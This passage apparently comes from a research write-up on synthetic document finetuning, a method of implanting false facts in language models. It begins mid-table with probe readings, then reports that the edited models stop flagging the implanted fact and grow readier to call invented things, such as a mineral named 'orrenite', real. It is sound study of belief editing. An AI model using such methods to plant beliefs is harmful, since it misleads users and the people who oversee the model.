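| SDF on a different false fact | False | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept the tag | False | 0.013 |

The SDF models no longer flagged the false fact they had learned, but they still flagged others. This supports Slocum and colleagues' finding that SDF changes how a model represents a claim. However, the model trained to accept the tag gave an equally low reading while it still had the old answer, so a low reading does not show that an edit has overwritten a fact. The training also weakened this signal more generally, as the count for false statements in an ordinary system prompt, without the tag, fell from 1.74 to about 0.3.

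Ordinary SDF also had the side effect of making models more likely to rate invented things as real. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called "orrenite". The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After SDF on a single false fact, this rose to 34.3%, compared with 11.6% in the model trained to accept the tag. The models still gave real things a probability of about 95%.

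Part of SDF's success may therefore come from making a model more ready to accept unfamiliar claims in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SDF models still flagged most other false facts. The size of this side effect may also depend on the training setup, since Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 and mixed them with web text.
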